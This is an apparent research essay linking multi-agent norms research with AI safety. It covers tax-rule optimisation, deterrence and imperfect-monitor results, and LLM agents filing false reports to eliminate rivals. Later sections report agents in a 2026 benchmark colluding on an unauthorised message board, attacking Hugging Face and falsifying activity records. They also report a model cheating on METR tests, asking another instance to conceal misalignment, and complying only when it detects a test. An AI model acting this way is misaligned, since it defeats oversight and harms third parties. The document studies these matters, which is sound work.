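Montes and Sierra treat each norm as a rule with adjustable numbers, such as the size of a fine. The designer decides which numbers may vary and writes a formula to score each value. A computer then searches for the numbers that give the highest alignment, defined here as the average score of a simulated society's final state.

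The simulated society has 200 agents with random starting wealth between 0 and 100, and ten of them always try to evade tax. One norm sets a tax rate for each fifth of the population, ranked by wealth. The proceeds grow by 5 percent, and a second norm divides them among the fifths. A third norm sets the probability of catching an evader, capped at 50 percent because real tax authorities also struggle to catch evaders. The fourth sets the fine that a caught evader pays on top of the tax. The search can adjust twelve numbers in all.

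The equality score is 1 − 2 × the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone is equally wealthy and close to 1 when one person owns everything. Fairness means that evaders should end up poor, and its score is 2 × the share of evaders in the poorest fifth − 1. The search uses a genetic algorithm that keeps 100 candidate sets of rules, blends the better ones and repeats. It scores each candidate over 500 simulated runs of ten rounds.

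Montes and Sierra ran the search for each value separately, for a formula that multiplies the two scores, and for the highest "compatibility". The compatibility of two values under a set of norms is the lower of their two scores.

| Target of the search | Chance of catching an evader | Fine | Equality | Fairness | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no taxes) | 0 | 0 | 0.34 | −0.59 | −0.59 |
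| Equality | 44% | 61% | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 45% | 56% | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Both, multiplied | 31% | 77% | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Compatibility | 45% | 85% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The rules for equality lowered the Gini index from about 0.33 to about 0.03, with tax rates between 20 and 35 percent. They also let most evaders become the richest agents, because the formula for equality did not account for evasion. The rules for fairness were much harsher, taking 72 and 66 percent from the two richest fifths, where undetected evaders tended to be, and giving the largest share of the proceeds to the middle fifth. The poorest fifth paid and received almost nothing, so evaders who fell into it stayed there. Many honest agents also became poor.

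Measuring compatibility lets the designer quantify harmful side effects, one of the standard safety problems, before the rules take effect, but only for values that someone has written down.

The designer may also want to know how much each norm contributes to alignment. Montes and Sierra measure this with the Shapley value. A norm's Shapley value is the average rise in alignment when it joins the norms already in force, taken over every order in which the norms can be introduced. Four norms have 24 such orders. To "remove" a norm, they set its parameters to values that have no effect, such as a tax rate of zero.

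| Norm | Rules for equality | Rules for fairness | Rules for both, multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Catching evaders | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

The values in the first column add up to 0.61, which equals the improvement in equality over a society without taxes. Almost all of that improvement comes from collecting taxes, so a designer who cared only about equality could do without inspectors. For fairness, catching evaders and fining them contribute similar amounts, which makes sense because fines have no effect unless someone is caught.

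Taxes may still affect alignment in the last column despite the zero, because a norm can raise alignment in some combinations and lower it in others, and these changes can average to zero. Montes and Sierra prove that a zero means a useless norm only if adding a norm never lowers alignment, and of their three sets of rules, only the one for equality met that condition. The last column also contains a small error, because it adds up to 0.83 while their appendix gives 0.88.

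### How often does a platform have to catch violations?

The evaders in the tax simulation evade tax whatever the penalty. *Design and evaluation of norm-aware agents based on Normative Markov Decision Processes* (Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues, 2016) models agents that take norms into account when they plan. A Markov decision process represents a series of decisions by listing the possible states and actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each state. The normative version adds the norms and the probability that the authorities will detect a violation of each one. In *Reasoning about Norm Compliance with Rational Agents* (Fagundes, Billhardt and Ossowski), a self-interested agent of this kind breaks a norm when it expects more reward from breaking it than from complying.

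Suppose an agent gains 10 from a violation and a sanction takes away 25. If the platform detects half of all violations, the agent expects 10 − 0.5 × 25 = −2.5 and complies. If the platform detects only 30 percent, the agent expects 10 − 0.3 × 25 = +2.5 and breaks the rule. The break-even detection rate is 10/25, or 40 percent.

This assumes that an agent who gets caught keeps the 10. If the platform also takes back the 10, the agent's expected payoff from breaking the rule at a detection rate of 30 percent is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 25 = −0.5, so it complies. A marketplace that can reverse a fraudulent sale therefore needs fewer inspections than one that can only fine the seller.

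The same arithmetic applies to the tax rules for equality. An honest agent in the middle fifth pays 26 percent of its wealth each round, while an evader has a 44 percent chance of paying the tax plus a fine of 61 percent. The article's wording is unclear about whether the fine is a share of wealth or of the tax owed. If it is a share of wealth, the evader expects to pay 0.44 × (26 + 61), or about 38 percent of its wealth, and would do better to pay its taxes. If it is a share of the tax owed, the evader expects to pay only about 18 percent, and evasion is profitable. The difference doesn't affect the ten evaders' behavior, but a society of agents that calculated their expected losses might have no evaders under the first reading and 200 under the second.

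Most agents won't know the detection rate in advance. In *Reinforcement learning of normative monitoring intensities*, Li, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016) had agents learn it by trial and error. The agents found violations more rewarding when enforcement was lax and less attractive as it tightened. This might only partly reassure a safety researcher, since an agent that learns about enforcement this way has to break some rules.

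### Rules that a monitor can check

Using a detection probability assumes that inspectors recognise a violation when they see one. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, studied what a designer should do when monitors can't always tell. In their running example, cars on a ring road must not exceed 60 mph between two points. A car can travel at 60, 70 or 80, but the camera can tell only whether it is going faster than 70. If the car does 80, the camera detects a violation. At 60 or 70 the camera gets the same reading, so the monitor returns "undefined" and can never confirm that a driver kept to the limit.

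A better camera may be expensive or impossible, so Alechina and colleagues change the norm instead. Given the original norm and the yes-or-no questions that the monitor can answer, their algorithm computes a replacement that the monitor can always judge. They prove that no other such replacement would miss fewer violations of the original. For the ring road, the natural replacement forbids 80 and tolerates 70.

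Designers may also have to choose between imperfect monitors. On a long motorway, they could install a few accurate cameras, which in effect forbids speeding only near the cameras, or many cheap ones, which covers more road but requires a different limit. Another example from the same source is a university that requires lecturers to return proper feedback by a deadline. Software can't easily judge whether feedback is proper, but it can check that a message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text on each part of the work.

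Alechina and colleagues give two reasons to compute the replacement rule explicitly. The designer can check whether the enforceable rule comes close enough to the intended one, and agents can find out which rule is actually in force before they decide whether to comply. The first reason applies directly to language-model agents. A safety researcher would probably reject the second, because it would mean telling a possibly hostile agent what is monitored.

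Monitoring also takes resources. *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems* (Criado, 2018) notes that proposals for monitoring norms often assume that monitoring takes no resources or that monitors have unlimited resources. It studies monitors with limited resources.

### A test case from 2026

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, approached the same subject from the safety side. They put language-model agents into three simulated environments where one agent's gain comes at the expense of others. In the first, agents post advertisements on social media and compete for votes from simulated users. In the second, chatbots compete to answer users' requests. In the third, fishing companies share a lake and can ruin it by overfishing. The norms come from real documents, including Meta's advertising policies and a United Nations code for fisheries. Each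 simulation lasts 15 rounds, and agents may report each other for breaking the norms.

Half of the agents in each simulation are bad. Some are copies of Qwen3-Next-80B that Ye and Steinhardt trained further on bad advice and insecure code, material unrelated to advertising, chatbots or fish. Others are the same model with one of three prompts. The mildest tells the agent to win at all costs, the next hints at misusing reports, and the third explicitly tells the agent to use reports as a weapon. Ye and Steinhardt combined three environments with four types of bad agent and ran each of the 12 settings eight times. Another model, GPT-5 mini, judged which agents had actually broken a norm. Its verdicts on individual agents agreed with those of a more expensive judge 81 to 89 percent of the time, and it missed violations more often than it invented them.

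At first, any report immediately removed the accused agent, which then earned nothing for the rest of the simulation. The specially trained bad agents filed many false reports against competitors in the advertising and chatbot environments, although nobody had trained them to. Some reasoned explicitly about using reports to eliminate rivals. The platform removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing environment, the same agents mostly filed accurate reports, probably because a company that overfishes harms everyone else on the lake. Agents prompted to win at all costs filed so many false reports that most fishing companies were gone within three rounds.

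Ye and Steinhardt then compared five ways of handling reports. After every round, they measured the share of violators and the share of compliant agents that the platform had removed, and combined the two into one score. Random removal would score 1, and higher scores are better.

| Mechanism | What happens after a report | Lowest score | Highest score | Settings where it was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
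| Naive | The platform removes the accused | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0 |
| Checked | A small language model checks the report first | 0.92 | 5.07 | 2 |
| Backfire | As Checked, but the platform removes the reporter if the check fails | 0.72 | 6.83 | 5 |
| RepVote | The platform checks only when the reporters' combined reputation is high enough | 1.25 | 7.65 | 1 |
| EscRepVote | As RepVote, but false reports cost more reputation each time | 1.77 | 4.47 | 4 |

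In RepVote, an agent's reputation is (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*), where *v* is the number of its reports that the check confirmed and *f* the number it rejected. A new agent starts at 2/3, which is just enough for its report alone to trigger a check. One false report lowers its reputation to 1/2. But the agent can return to 2/3 with two valid reports and then lie again, which Ye and Steinhardt call reputation laundering.

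EscRepVote replaces *f*, the number of false reports, with 3 × (1 + 2 + … + *f*). The first false report lowers a new agent's reputation to 1/3, and the agent needs six valid reports to return to 2/3. After three false reports, it needs 36 valid reports to recover, compared with six in RepVote. An agent making 300 reports could make 100 of them false in RepVote without dropping below 2/3, but only nine in EscRepVote.

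EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. Backfire came first more often than EscRepVote, mainly when the prompts encouraged agents to misuse reports, but it did worse than random removal against the specially trained chatbots. Backfire punishes an honest mistake as harshly as repeated lying. Ye and Steinhardt reasonably recommend EscRepVote for a platform that doesn't know what kind of bad agent to expect.

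The exact scores are less reliable than the overall pattern. EscRepVote scored 3.93 over eight runs in the chatbot environment with the mildest prompt, and 3.13 over four runs in a separate test with the same settings. Many gaps between mechanisms are smaller than this 0.80 difference. Ye and Steinhardt write that Checked beat Naive in all 12 settings, but their figures show a tie at 0.92 in one.

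### Which of these questions had research on norms already asked?

Ye and Steinhardt list 36 references, and none is to research on norms as defined here, though they do cite Robert Axelrod's 1986 article on the evolution of norms and an economist's work on how communities enforce them. This would mean little for an ordinary safety paper, but it means more for one about enforcing norms in multi-agent systems, where we would expect far more than 1 percent of the relevant work to come from this field.

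Researchers on norms have long studied what to do when a monitor can't tell whether a norm was violated. The judge in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, where 0.5 means "uncertain", much like the speed camera's "undefined". But Alechina and colleagues can prove which cases their monitor will be unable to decide, while a language model's 0.5 is only its own estimate. They would also suggest changing the norm. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters has to decide whether an advertisement breaks the rule against deceptive claims. It might do better with a narrower rule, such as one against quoting customer reviews that aren't in the seller's product file. Some deception would go unpunished, but the platform would make fewer mistakes about the rest. The narrower rule would still catch some of the violations that Ye and Steinhardt observed, since these included fake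 endorsements.

AI safety research also misses earlier work on the expense of checking. Ye and Steinhardt chose a small checker because large ones would be too expensive at scale, and EscRepVote used it less than Checked did in 8 of the 12 settings. Criado had published an article on monitoring norms with limited resources eight years earlier.

The older work had gone further on sanctions. Ye and Steinhardt use only permanent removal and leave milder penalties, such as temporary suspension, for future research. They call it an open question how to balance proportionate penalties against deterrence. Fagundes and colleagues already offer a way to answer it for agents that calculate their payoffs. Suppose an advertiser earns 5 a round honestly and 7 by lying. With ten rounds still to come, removal would cost it 50, so a detection rate above 4 percent deters the lie. With one round still to come,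 removal costs only 5, and the platform has to detect more than 40 percent of lies. In the last round removal costs nothing, so no detection rate is high enough. A fine, or a deposit that the platform can keep, would avoid this problem.

Ye and Steinhardt's score records which agents the platform removed, so it doesn't measure deterrence. A platform could score well by removing bad agents even if those that stay behave as badly as before. Removing bad agents is useful, but it takes a lot of resources if new ones keep arriving.

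The three older results leave out false accusations. Inspectors in the tax simulation never fine an honest taxpayer, the detection probability in a normative Markov decision process applies only to violations, and the speed camera never records a speed higher than the true one. Ye and Steinhardt show that language-model agents will exploit a platform that trusts accusations, which changes the earlier calculation. If a violation is again worth 10 and the sanction is 25, a violator who is caught 50 percent of the time expects 10 − 0.5 × 25 = −2.5. An honest agent with a 20 percent chance of being wrongly sanctioned expects −0.2 × 25 = −5, so breaking the rule is the better choice. To deter violations at these values, the violator's chance of being sanctioned must exceed the honest agent's by more than 40 percentage points. When a platform punishes good agents nearly as often as bad ones, as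 the naive mechanism did, even a huge sanction deters hardly anyone.

Montes and Sierra's tools would suit the last part of Ye and Steinhardt's problem, choosing the settings. EscRepVote has a starting reputation, a threshold for checking and a penalty factor. Ye and Steinhardt tried four penalty factors and kept the other settings fixed. A search could vary all the settings together to make two values, "remove violators" and "spare the innocent", as compatible as possible. Shapley values would then measure how much checking, reputation and growing penalties each contributed.

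Such a search would take far too much computation in its original form. With up to 500 generations of 100 candidates and 500 runs each, the tax search could take 25 million runs, which is feasible when each run is simple arithmetic. But even the smallest advertising simulation has 16 agents acting in up to 15 rounds, so the same search could need about 6 billion decisions by a large language model, not counting the simulated users. A safety researcher would need a less demanding search, perhaps with small models in place of large ones.

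### Are the simulations too simple?

A safety researcher could fairly object that most of this work relies on small simulations, values that a designer wrote by hand, and agents whose behaviour is predictable. An advanced AI system might evade the tax rules in a way that nobody listed among its options. Montes and Sierra concede much of this. Their agents do not reason about whether to obey, their search space is small, and they warn that the model doesn't reliably represent real tax policy. They also expect the best rules to change with the kinds of agents in the society. The case for reading them rests on their method rather than their tax rates.

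The objection affects the three results to different degrees. The proof about imperfect monitors does not depend on how clever the agents are. A speed camera that can't distinguish 60 from 70 can't do so no matter who is driving, and knowing this matters more when the driver is more capable. The deterrence calculation is more vulnerable to the objection because it assumes that agents weigh gains against losses. Ye and Steinhardt cite evidence that language models often don't behave as rational players. Their own results are mixed. The specially trained agents adapted their reports to the environment, as a calculating agent would, but filed false reports at about the same rate whether they had 15 competitors or 63.

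A designer who writes values by hand may not need to invent precise numbers. In *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020) ask decision makers only to rank their values and to say which norms promote which values. In their example, a country chooses rules for an airport border. One candidate norm lets everybody cross freely, and the others require documents, security checks or customs forms. If the country ranks free movement above safety, the method selects only the open border, because it conflicts with every check. People still have to supply the ranking, but on the safety side, Ye and Steinhardt also relied on human input, taking their norms from company policies written by hand.

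Ye and Steinhardt's simulations are also small, with at most 64 agents, and they acknowledge that dividing agents into good and bad is a simplification. But they use real language models as agents, which is an advantage over all the other work discussed here. Since they have published their code, someone could replace permanent removal with fines of different sizes and see whether violations become rarer near the predicted break-even point. If they don't, a platform should not count on deterring language-model agents and would have to rely on removing the bad ones.

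## What does research on norms miss by ignoring AI safety?

Norms researchers miss evidence about how capable, trained agents treat rules, tests and the limits of the systems they run in. Two papers on value alignment are good test cases because they state their assumptions openly. Sierra and colleagues assume that the system changes only in ways its rules allow. Montes and Sierra assume perfect enforcement in their tax example and let the designer decide what each value means.

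### A world that only permitted actions can change

Sierra and colleagues base their method on four postulates. Agents are separate from the social world in which they act. That world has a fixed ontology, or list of the kinds of things that can exist in it. At any moment it has a single state, the same for all agents. The state changes only through admissible events and through actions that comply with the regulations. Pablo Noriega, one of the co-authors, had helped write the postulates for an earlier paper with Verhagen and colleagues, *A manifesto for conscientious design of hybrid online social systems*. They had in mind community forums, social media, e-commerce and games, where people and software take part together.

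For such systems, the last postulate is less naive than it looks. Auction software ignores bids that arrive after closing time, so a late bid can't change who wins the painting. This design makes the postulate true, but only of the records the software keeps.

Suppose three bidders value a painting at 100, 90 and 60, and the price rises until only one is left. If they bid honestly, it stops at about 90. If the two who value it most agree by telephone that one of them will stay out, it stops at about 60. The agreement loses the seller about 30, but every bid was admissible and the auction's ontology doesn't include the phone call.

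The degree of alignment has the same flaw. It averages an agent's preferences over the transitions in the model, and the phone call isn't one of them, so the call can't lower the score. More computing power wouldn't help. For the prisoner's dilemma, Sierra and colleagues sampled 20,000 paths of ten games each, but a million paths would still contain only the moves they had listed.

### What supposedly isolated agents did in July 2026

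Something like the phone call happened on a large scale in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark, intending to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although agents recognised that this was outside their tasks. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research and was under contract to METR.

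This contradicts most of the closed-world picture. OpenAI's plan did not include a message board, the agents that found it knew things the others didn't, and the actions with the worst consequences broke the rules.

The agents also developed coordination norms, using terms such as "hold", "veto" and "owner". According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), David Rein, a METR researcher who did not work on the report, saw a dialect and a hierarchy in the exchanges and called the result a "complex mini-society of AIs". Norms researchers would call these rules conventions. They have studied how conventions spread for decades, but usually in groups that somebody deliberately set up. The designers of these agents had not planned for a group, and the group's conventions mostly helped it cheat on a test.

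Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task because the results would help the others. This does not fit models of deterrence, which usually assume that agents care only about their own gains and losses. Suppose a violation gains the violator nothing but is worth 1 to each of 100 other agents, and the platform detects every violation and fines the violator 25. A selfish agent would lose 25, so it complies. An agent that counts the others' gains as its own would come out 75 ahead, so it breaks the rule even though it is certain to be caught. The fine would have to exceed 100 to deter it.

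It's uncertain whether the agents in July valued each other's success. Wijk and colleagues inferred motives partly from the reasoning that agents wrote down, and they had AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, do much of the reading. Mother Jones reports that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the hack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have caught one. The speed camera in the research on imperfect monitors is inaccurate, but there is no reason to suspect it of favoring the drivers.

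### Perfect enforcement in a society with tax evaders

Montes and Sierra write that their running example assumes regimentation, which lets them leave out how agents make decisions. Yet the example contains tax evaders, and no set of rules can catch them more than half of the time. The two statements are compatible only if enforcement is perfect except in detecting evaders, a weakness the designer chose in advance. A caught evader always pays. No agent hides its wealth, bribes an inspector or leaves the society, and the state of the world includes everyone's exact wealth, so the designer can measure equality without error.

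OpenAI's attempt to isolate its agents was what the field calls regimentation, since it was meant to make communication impossible. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation in the field on how institutions regulate other institutions, had already objected that regimentation assumes somebody can build the hard constraint, for example by programming the agent directly or putting up a physical barrier.

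Large numbers of agents make this weakness worse. If each of 10,000 agents independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way around a barrier, about ten will find one on average, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 22,000. If the agents can communicate, one success may be enough for all of them. Copies of the same model are not independent, so the chance that none gets through is probably higher than this, but when one copy does get through, many others may too. A designer who treats the barrier as perfect also has no reason to monitor what happens on the other side of it.

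### Why a measured stand-in for a value can fail

Montes and Sierra give the designer "complete control on the meaning of values". The agents don't learn what equality is, and the search for the best rules maximises only a proxy for equality based on the Gini index. Safety researchers worry about this situation when they discuss reward hacking.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition. A policy is an agent's way of choosing actions. Let J₁(π) be the reward that policy π can expect under the proxy, and J₂(π) the reward it can expect under the true objective. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

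J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ would then look like an improvement and actually make things worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The human cares about all three rooms but gives the robot a simplified score.

| True worth of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Simplified score | Hackable? | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | |
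| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic alone outscores the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The attic and bedroom outscore the kitchen alone |

These results assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also act at random, the first row becomes hackable too. A robot that cleans only the kitchen has a true worth of 1 and a score of 0. A robot that cleans only the attic, on half of all days, has 0.5 for both. Switching from the first behavior to the second raises the score but lowers the true worth.

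Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If an agent may choose actions with any probabilities, and neither reward function gives every policy the same value, the pair is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order. The proof uses the fact that expected reward is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state. Roughly, if the rankings differ, some small change in those frequencies will raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. The result still holds when the agent is limited to policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy. If the agent is limited to a finite set of policies, however, there is always at least one unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward.

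The theorem is about an agent's policies, so it doesn't apply directly to a designer's choice of tax rules, but the definition does if sets of rules replace policies. Montes and Sierra's results already contain the pair it requires. The rules that best reconciled equality and fairness scored 0.74 on both, while the rules found for equality alone scored 0.95 on equality and −0.28 on fairness. A designer who cares about both values but writes down only equality would see a switch from the first set to the second as a gain of 0.21, even though fairness falls by 1.02.

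A designer looking at the same numbers could come to trust a bad proxy. Without taxes, equality scores 0.34 and fairness −0.59, so switching to the rules that reconcile the two values improves both. Fairness gets worse only with further optimisation for equality. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments with the same pattern, in which the true reward first rises with the proxy, then suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps rising. One study they cite built deliberately imperfect rewards for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

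They acknowledge that their definition is strict, perhaps too strict. It counts a pair as hackable even if no agent would ever find the troublesome policies, so a hackable proxy may never be hacked. They also wrote in 2022 that, with some care, developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues. The definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if its best policy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. Leaving the correlation aside, whether the proxy for the tax rules is hackable depends on the reference. Compared with no taxes, the rules for equality improve fairness from −0.59 to −0.28, so the proxy is not hackable. Compared with the rules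 that scored 0.74 on both values, they do much worse, so the proxy is hackable. A designer would therefore have to specify the alternative before calling the rules for equality a success.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers who optimise rewards have to limit either the possible policies or the optimisation. Montes and Sierra do both, for practical reasons. Their search can adjust only twelve numbers, within fixed bounds, and it stops once a set of rules scores above 0.9. These limits did not protect fairness, and they apply only to the designer's search. Agents that learn would search too, through whatever actions they could find, and the designer may not know how many there are.

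### Eleven hours or 270

METR (2026) ran into a proxy problem of its own in June, when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need for them. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

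| How METR treats detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates describe the same model on the same suite of tasks, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. METR considers none of them robust. It also thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate is not a fixed property of the model. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, though METR writes that their review did not change its conclusions.

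A degree of alignment is also a number computed from outcomes. If a designer estimated it from the behaviour of agents like this one, the estimate could depend heavily on how much of the cheating the designer had noticed and how the formula treated that cheating. Montes and Sierra avoid this problem by simulating agents that can cheat in only one way, which the designer knows about.

### Why an agent might obey only during tests

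Suppose the host of a marketplace tests each agent to admit only those that follow its rules. A trained agent could pass and then misbehave for two main reasons. It may have learned a goal that happens to agree with the rule in every test, like the agent that learned to look for red things where every door was red. Or it may recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

METR's report gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously. GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. In some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. None of this proves that the model obeyed rules only when watched. Much of its bad behaviour was fairly overt, which METR took as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would also catch something more serious.

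An agent that passes every test may still break a rule often once it is admitted. Suppose an agent goes through 300 tests without a violation. If it broke the rule 1 percent of the time, the chance of a clean record would be only about 5 percent, so the host may reasonably conclude that the true rate is below 1 percent. But suppose the agent recognises 99 percent of tests and always complies in those, and breaks the rule 20 percent of the time when it thinks nobody is watching. Each test then has a 0.2 percent chance of revealing a violation, and the chance of a clean record is about 55 percent. Once admitted, the agent could break the rule up to 20 percent of the time. If it recognised every test, no number of tests would reveal a violation.

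METR writes that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. It adds that ordinary pre-release tests can't rule this out, because doing so would take deep access to a developer's internal systems. The host of an open marketplace has no such access. Norms are attractive mainly because they don't require it, but without it the host can't tell an honest agent from one that is good at passing tests.

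### How far do the replies from research on norms hold?

Norms researchers could reply that they already know most of this, because much of the field studies rules that agents can break. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (2018) describes a consensus that agents in open systems may violate a norm if they are better off accepting the consequences, although it also mentions frameworks in which norms cannot be violated. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) criticises relying on a central authority, partly because this approach usually regiments norms (makes them impossible to violate). It proposes agents that consider norms and sanctions when deciding what to do.

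This answers the complaint about perfect enforcement well. The complaint fits Montes and Sierra's example better than it fits their field. The answer even covers part of the problem with tests. An agent that obeys when watched and cheats when unwatched is the ordinary self-interested agent of this literature, and moving from a test to real use lowers the chance of detection. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) also gives agents incentives to monitor each other. It proves that if the monitors are strategic too, no equilibrium can have perfect enforcement. A plausible intuition is that if nobody ever broke a rule, monitoring would stop being worth the effort, and agents would again gain by breaking rules. This result matters for any plan to use AI agents to police other AI agents.

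The reply works less well for the closed-world assumption, because even violations are usually events inside the model. In *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018), a system's model describes every transition that can occur, and an agent violates a norm when its path reaches a state that the norm forbids. The designer must have foreseen the violation, or the model would not contain that state. If an agent opens a message board that the designer didn't plan for, its path isn't in the model, so no rule or sanction covers it.

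That framework does offer a partial remedy. It revises norms while the system runs, using information about violations and about whether the system meets its overall objectives. If paintings keep selling for 60 although no bidder breaks a rule, the designer can infer from the mismatch that something is happening outside the model. The remedy works only if the harm affects one of the system's objectives. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's tests, so the damage it suffered would not have shown up in a score for how well those tests were going.

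Norms researchers can also reply that institutions exist for agents that their hosts did not build and do not trust. I think this reply holds as long as the platform controls what the agents want from it. A marketplace can withhold payment from sellers it suspects of conspiring without learning how they conspired. The reply is much weaker for agents that can run code and reach other systems, because they can get what they want elsewhere or tamper with the records the institution relies on. Wijk and colleagues report that in July, agents looked for ways to falsify records of their own activity, with some small-scale success.

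Norms researchers could account for agents leaving the states in their models, without knowing what the agents will do there, by adding a single state called "outside" with the worst score, −1. Suppose a strict norm scores 0.10 per transition while agents stay inside but drives them out on 8 percent of transitions, and a lenient norm scores 0.05 and drives them out on 1 percent. If the model ignores exits, the strict norm scores twice as high. If it counts them, the strict norm scores 0.92 × 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.012 and the lenient norm scores 0.99 × 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.0395, so the lenient norm is better.

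These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured real ones. But the rules and tasks that agents face probably affect how often they leave. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually those that OpenAI had unintentionally given a task that was impossible to complete within the rules.

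## Which surveys and papers have tried to connect the two?

A few surveys and papers cite both literatures. Most take their reason for worrying about alignment from AI safety research and a model or a list of earlier work from research on norms, and they change little in either field. Two research agendas from 2020 proposed that AI researchers consider many agents at once. A 2023 Oxford paper applied Sierra and colleagues' formula to AI systems, and a 2025 review covered 172 articles on value alignment. None of these four tested a trained model.

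### Two agendas from 2020

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) was written for AI researchers who already took the risk of human extinction seriously and wanted to do technical work on it. Critch and Krueger knew of no technical agenda that discussed the risk at length. They attributed this partly to computer scientists not being in the habit of publishing the possible harms of their own work. They therefore discuss the possible side effects of each of their 29 research directions.

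"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" sorts 29 research directions by how many people delegate a task and how many AI systems carry it out. In "single/single delegation", one person relies on one system, like the owner of a household robot. In "multi/multi delegation", many people rely on many systems, as when the residents of a city own self-driving cars of different makes. Research on norms mostly concerns multi/multi delegation. Twelve of the directions concern single/single delegation, four concern multi/multi delegation, and the other 13 fall in between.

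Critch and Krueger also ask, for each kind of delegation, whether people can comprehend the systems, instruct them and control them. Designers of norms instruct systems by prescribing rules and control them by enforcing those rules, so research on norms clearly fits the agenda. But the agenda does less to direct readers to that research. The five earlier agendas that Critch and Krueger compare with their own, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, all come from AI safety.

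They did give safety researchers a reason to care about institutions. They wrote that fairness and accountability, though not usually considered safety problems, could become matters of survival once AI systems have much more influence on the world, just as badly governed human institutions can already endanger the public. They also wrote that the AI systems of 2020 were too limited to threaten humanity's existence.

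*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) went much further into research on norms. Seven of the eight authors worked at DeepMind, and the eighth, Allan Dafoe, worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. They wrote it for a NeurIPS workshop, and in a footnote they mention Critch and Krueger's agenda as one from the AI safety community that partly emphasises cooperation. The paper cites at least eleven pieces of research on norms, including a 2006 introduction to the field by Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen and a 2011 article on the field's open issues by Criado and two colleagues. It also cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Christiano's 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. Ye and Steinhardt, who cited no research on norms in 2026, could have found the field through it.

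Dafoe and colleagues define cooperative AI as research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They call alignment "vertical" coordination, because a machine serves a person whose wishes take priority, and cooperation "horizontal" coordination, because the wishes of several parties count. If alignment succeeds, the person and the machine want the same thing, which is only an edge case among cooperation problems. Cooperative AI takes each agent's preferences as given.

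Under this division of labour, cooperative AI researchers take preferences as given and don't need to ask whether an agent learned the preferences its developers intended, while alignment researchers don't need to ask what happens when two well-aligned agents serve owners who disagree. Each field could be right to ignore the other's question, but this leaves a gap, because a platform that hosts agents of unknown quality has both problems.

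### How the meaning of "norm" changed

Dafoe and colleagues took their definition of norms from philosophy and economics. They define a convention as a shared pattern of behaviour where everyone's interests coincide, such as driving on the right. A norm is a similar pattern where interests partly conflict, maintained by social rewards and sanctions. They use "institution" for a society's formal allocation of roles, powers and resources.

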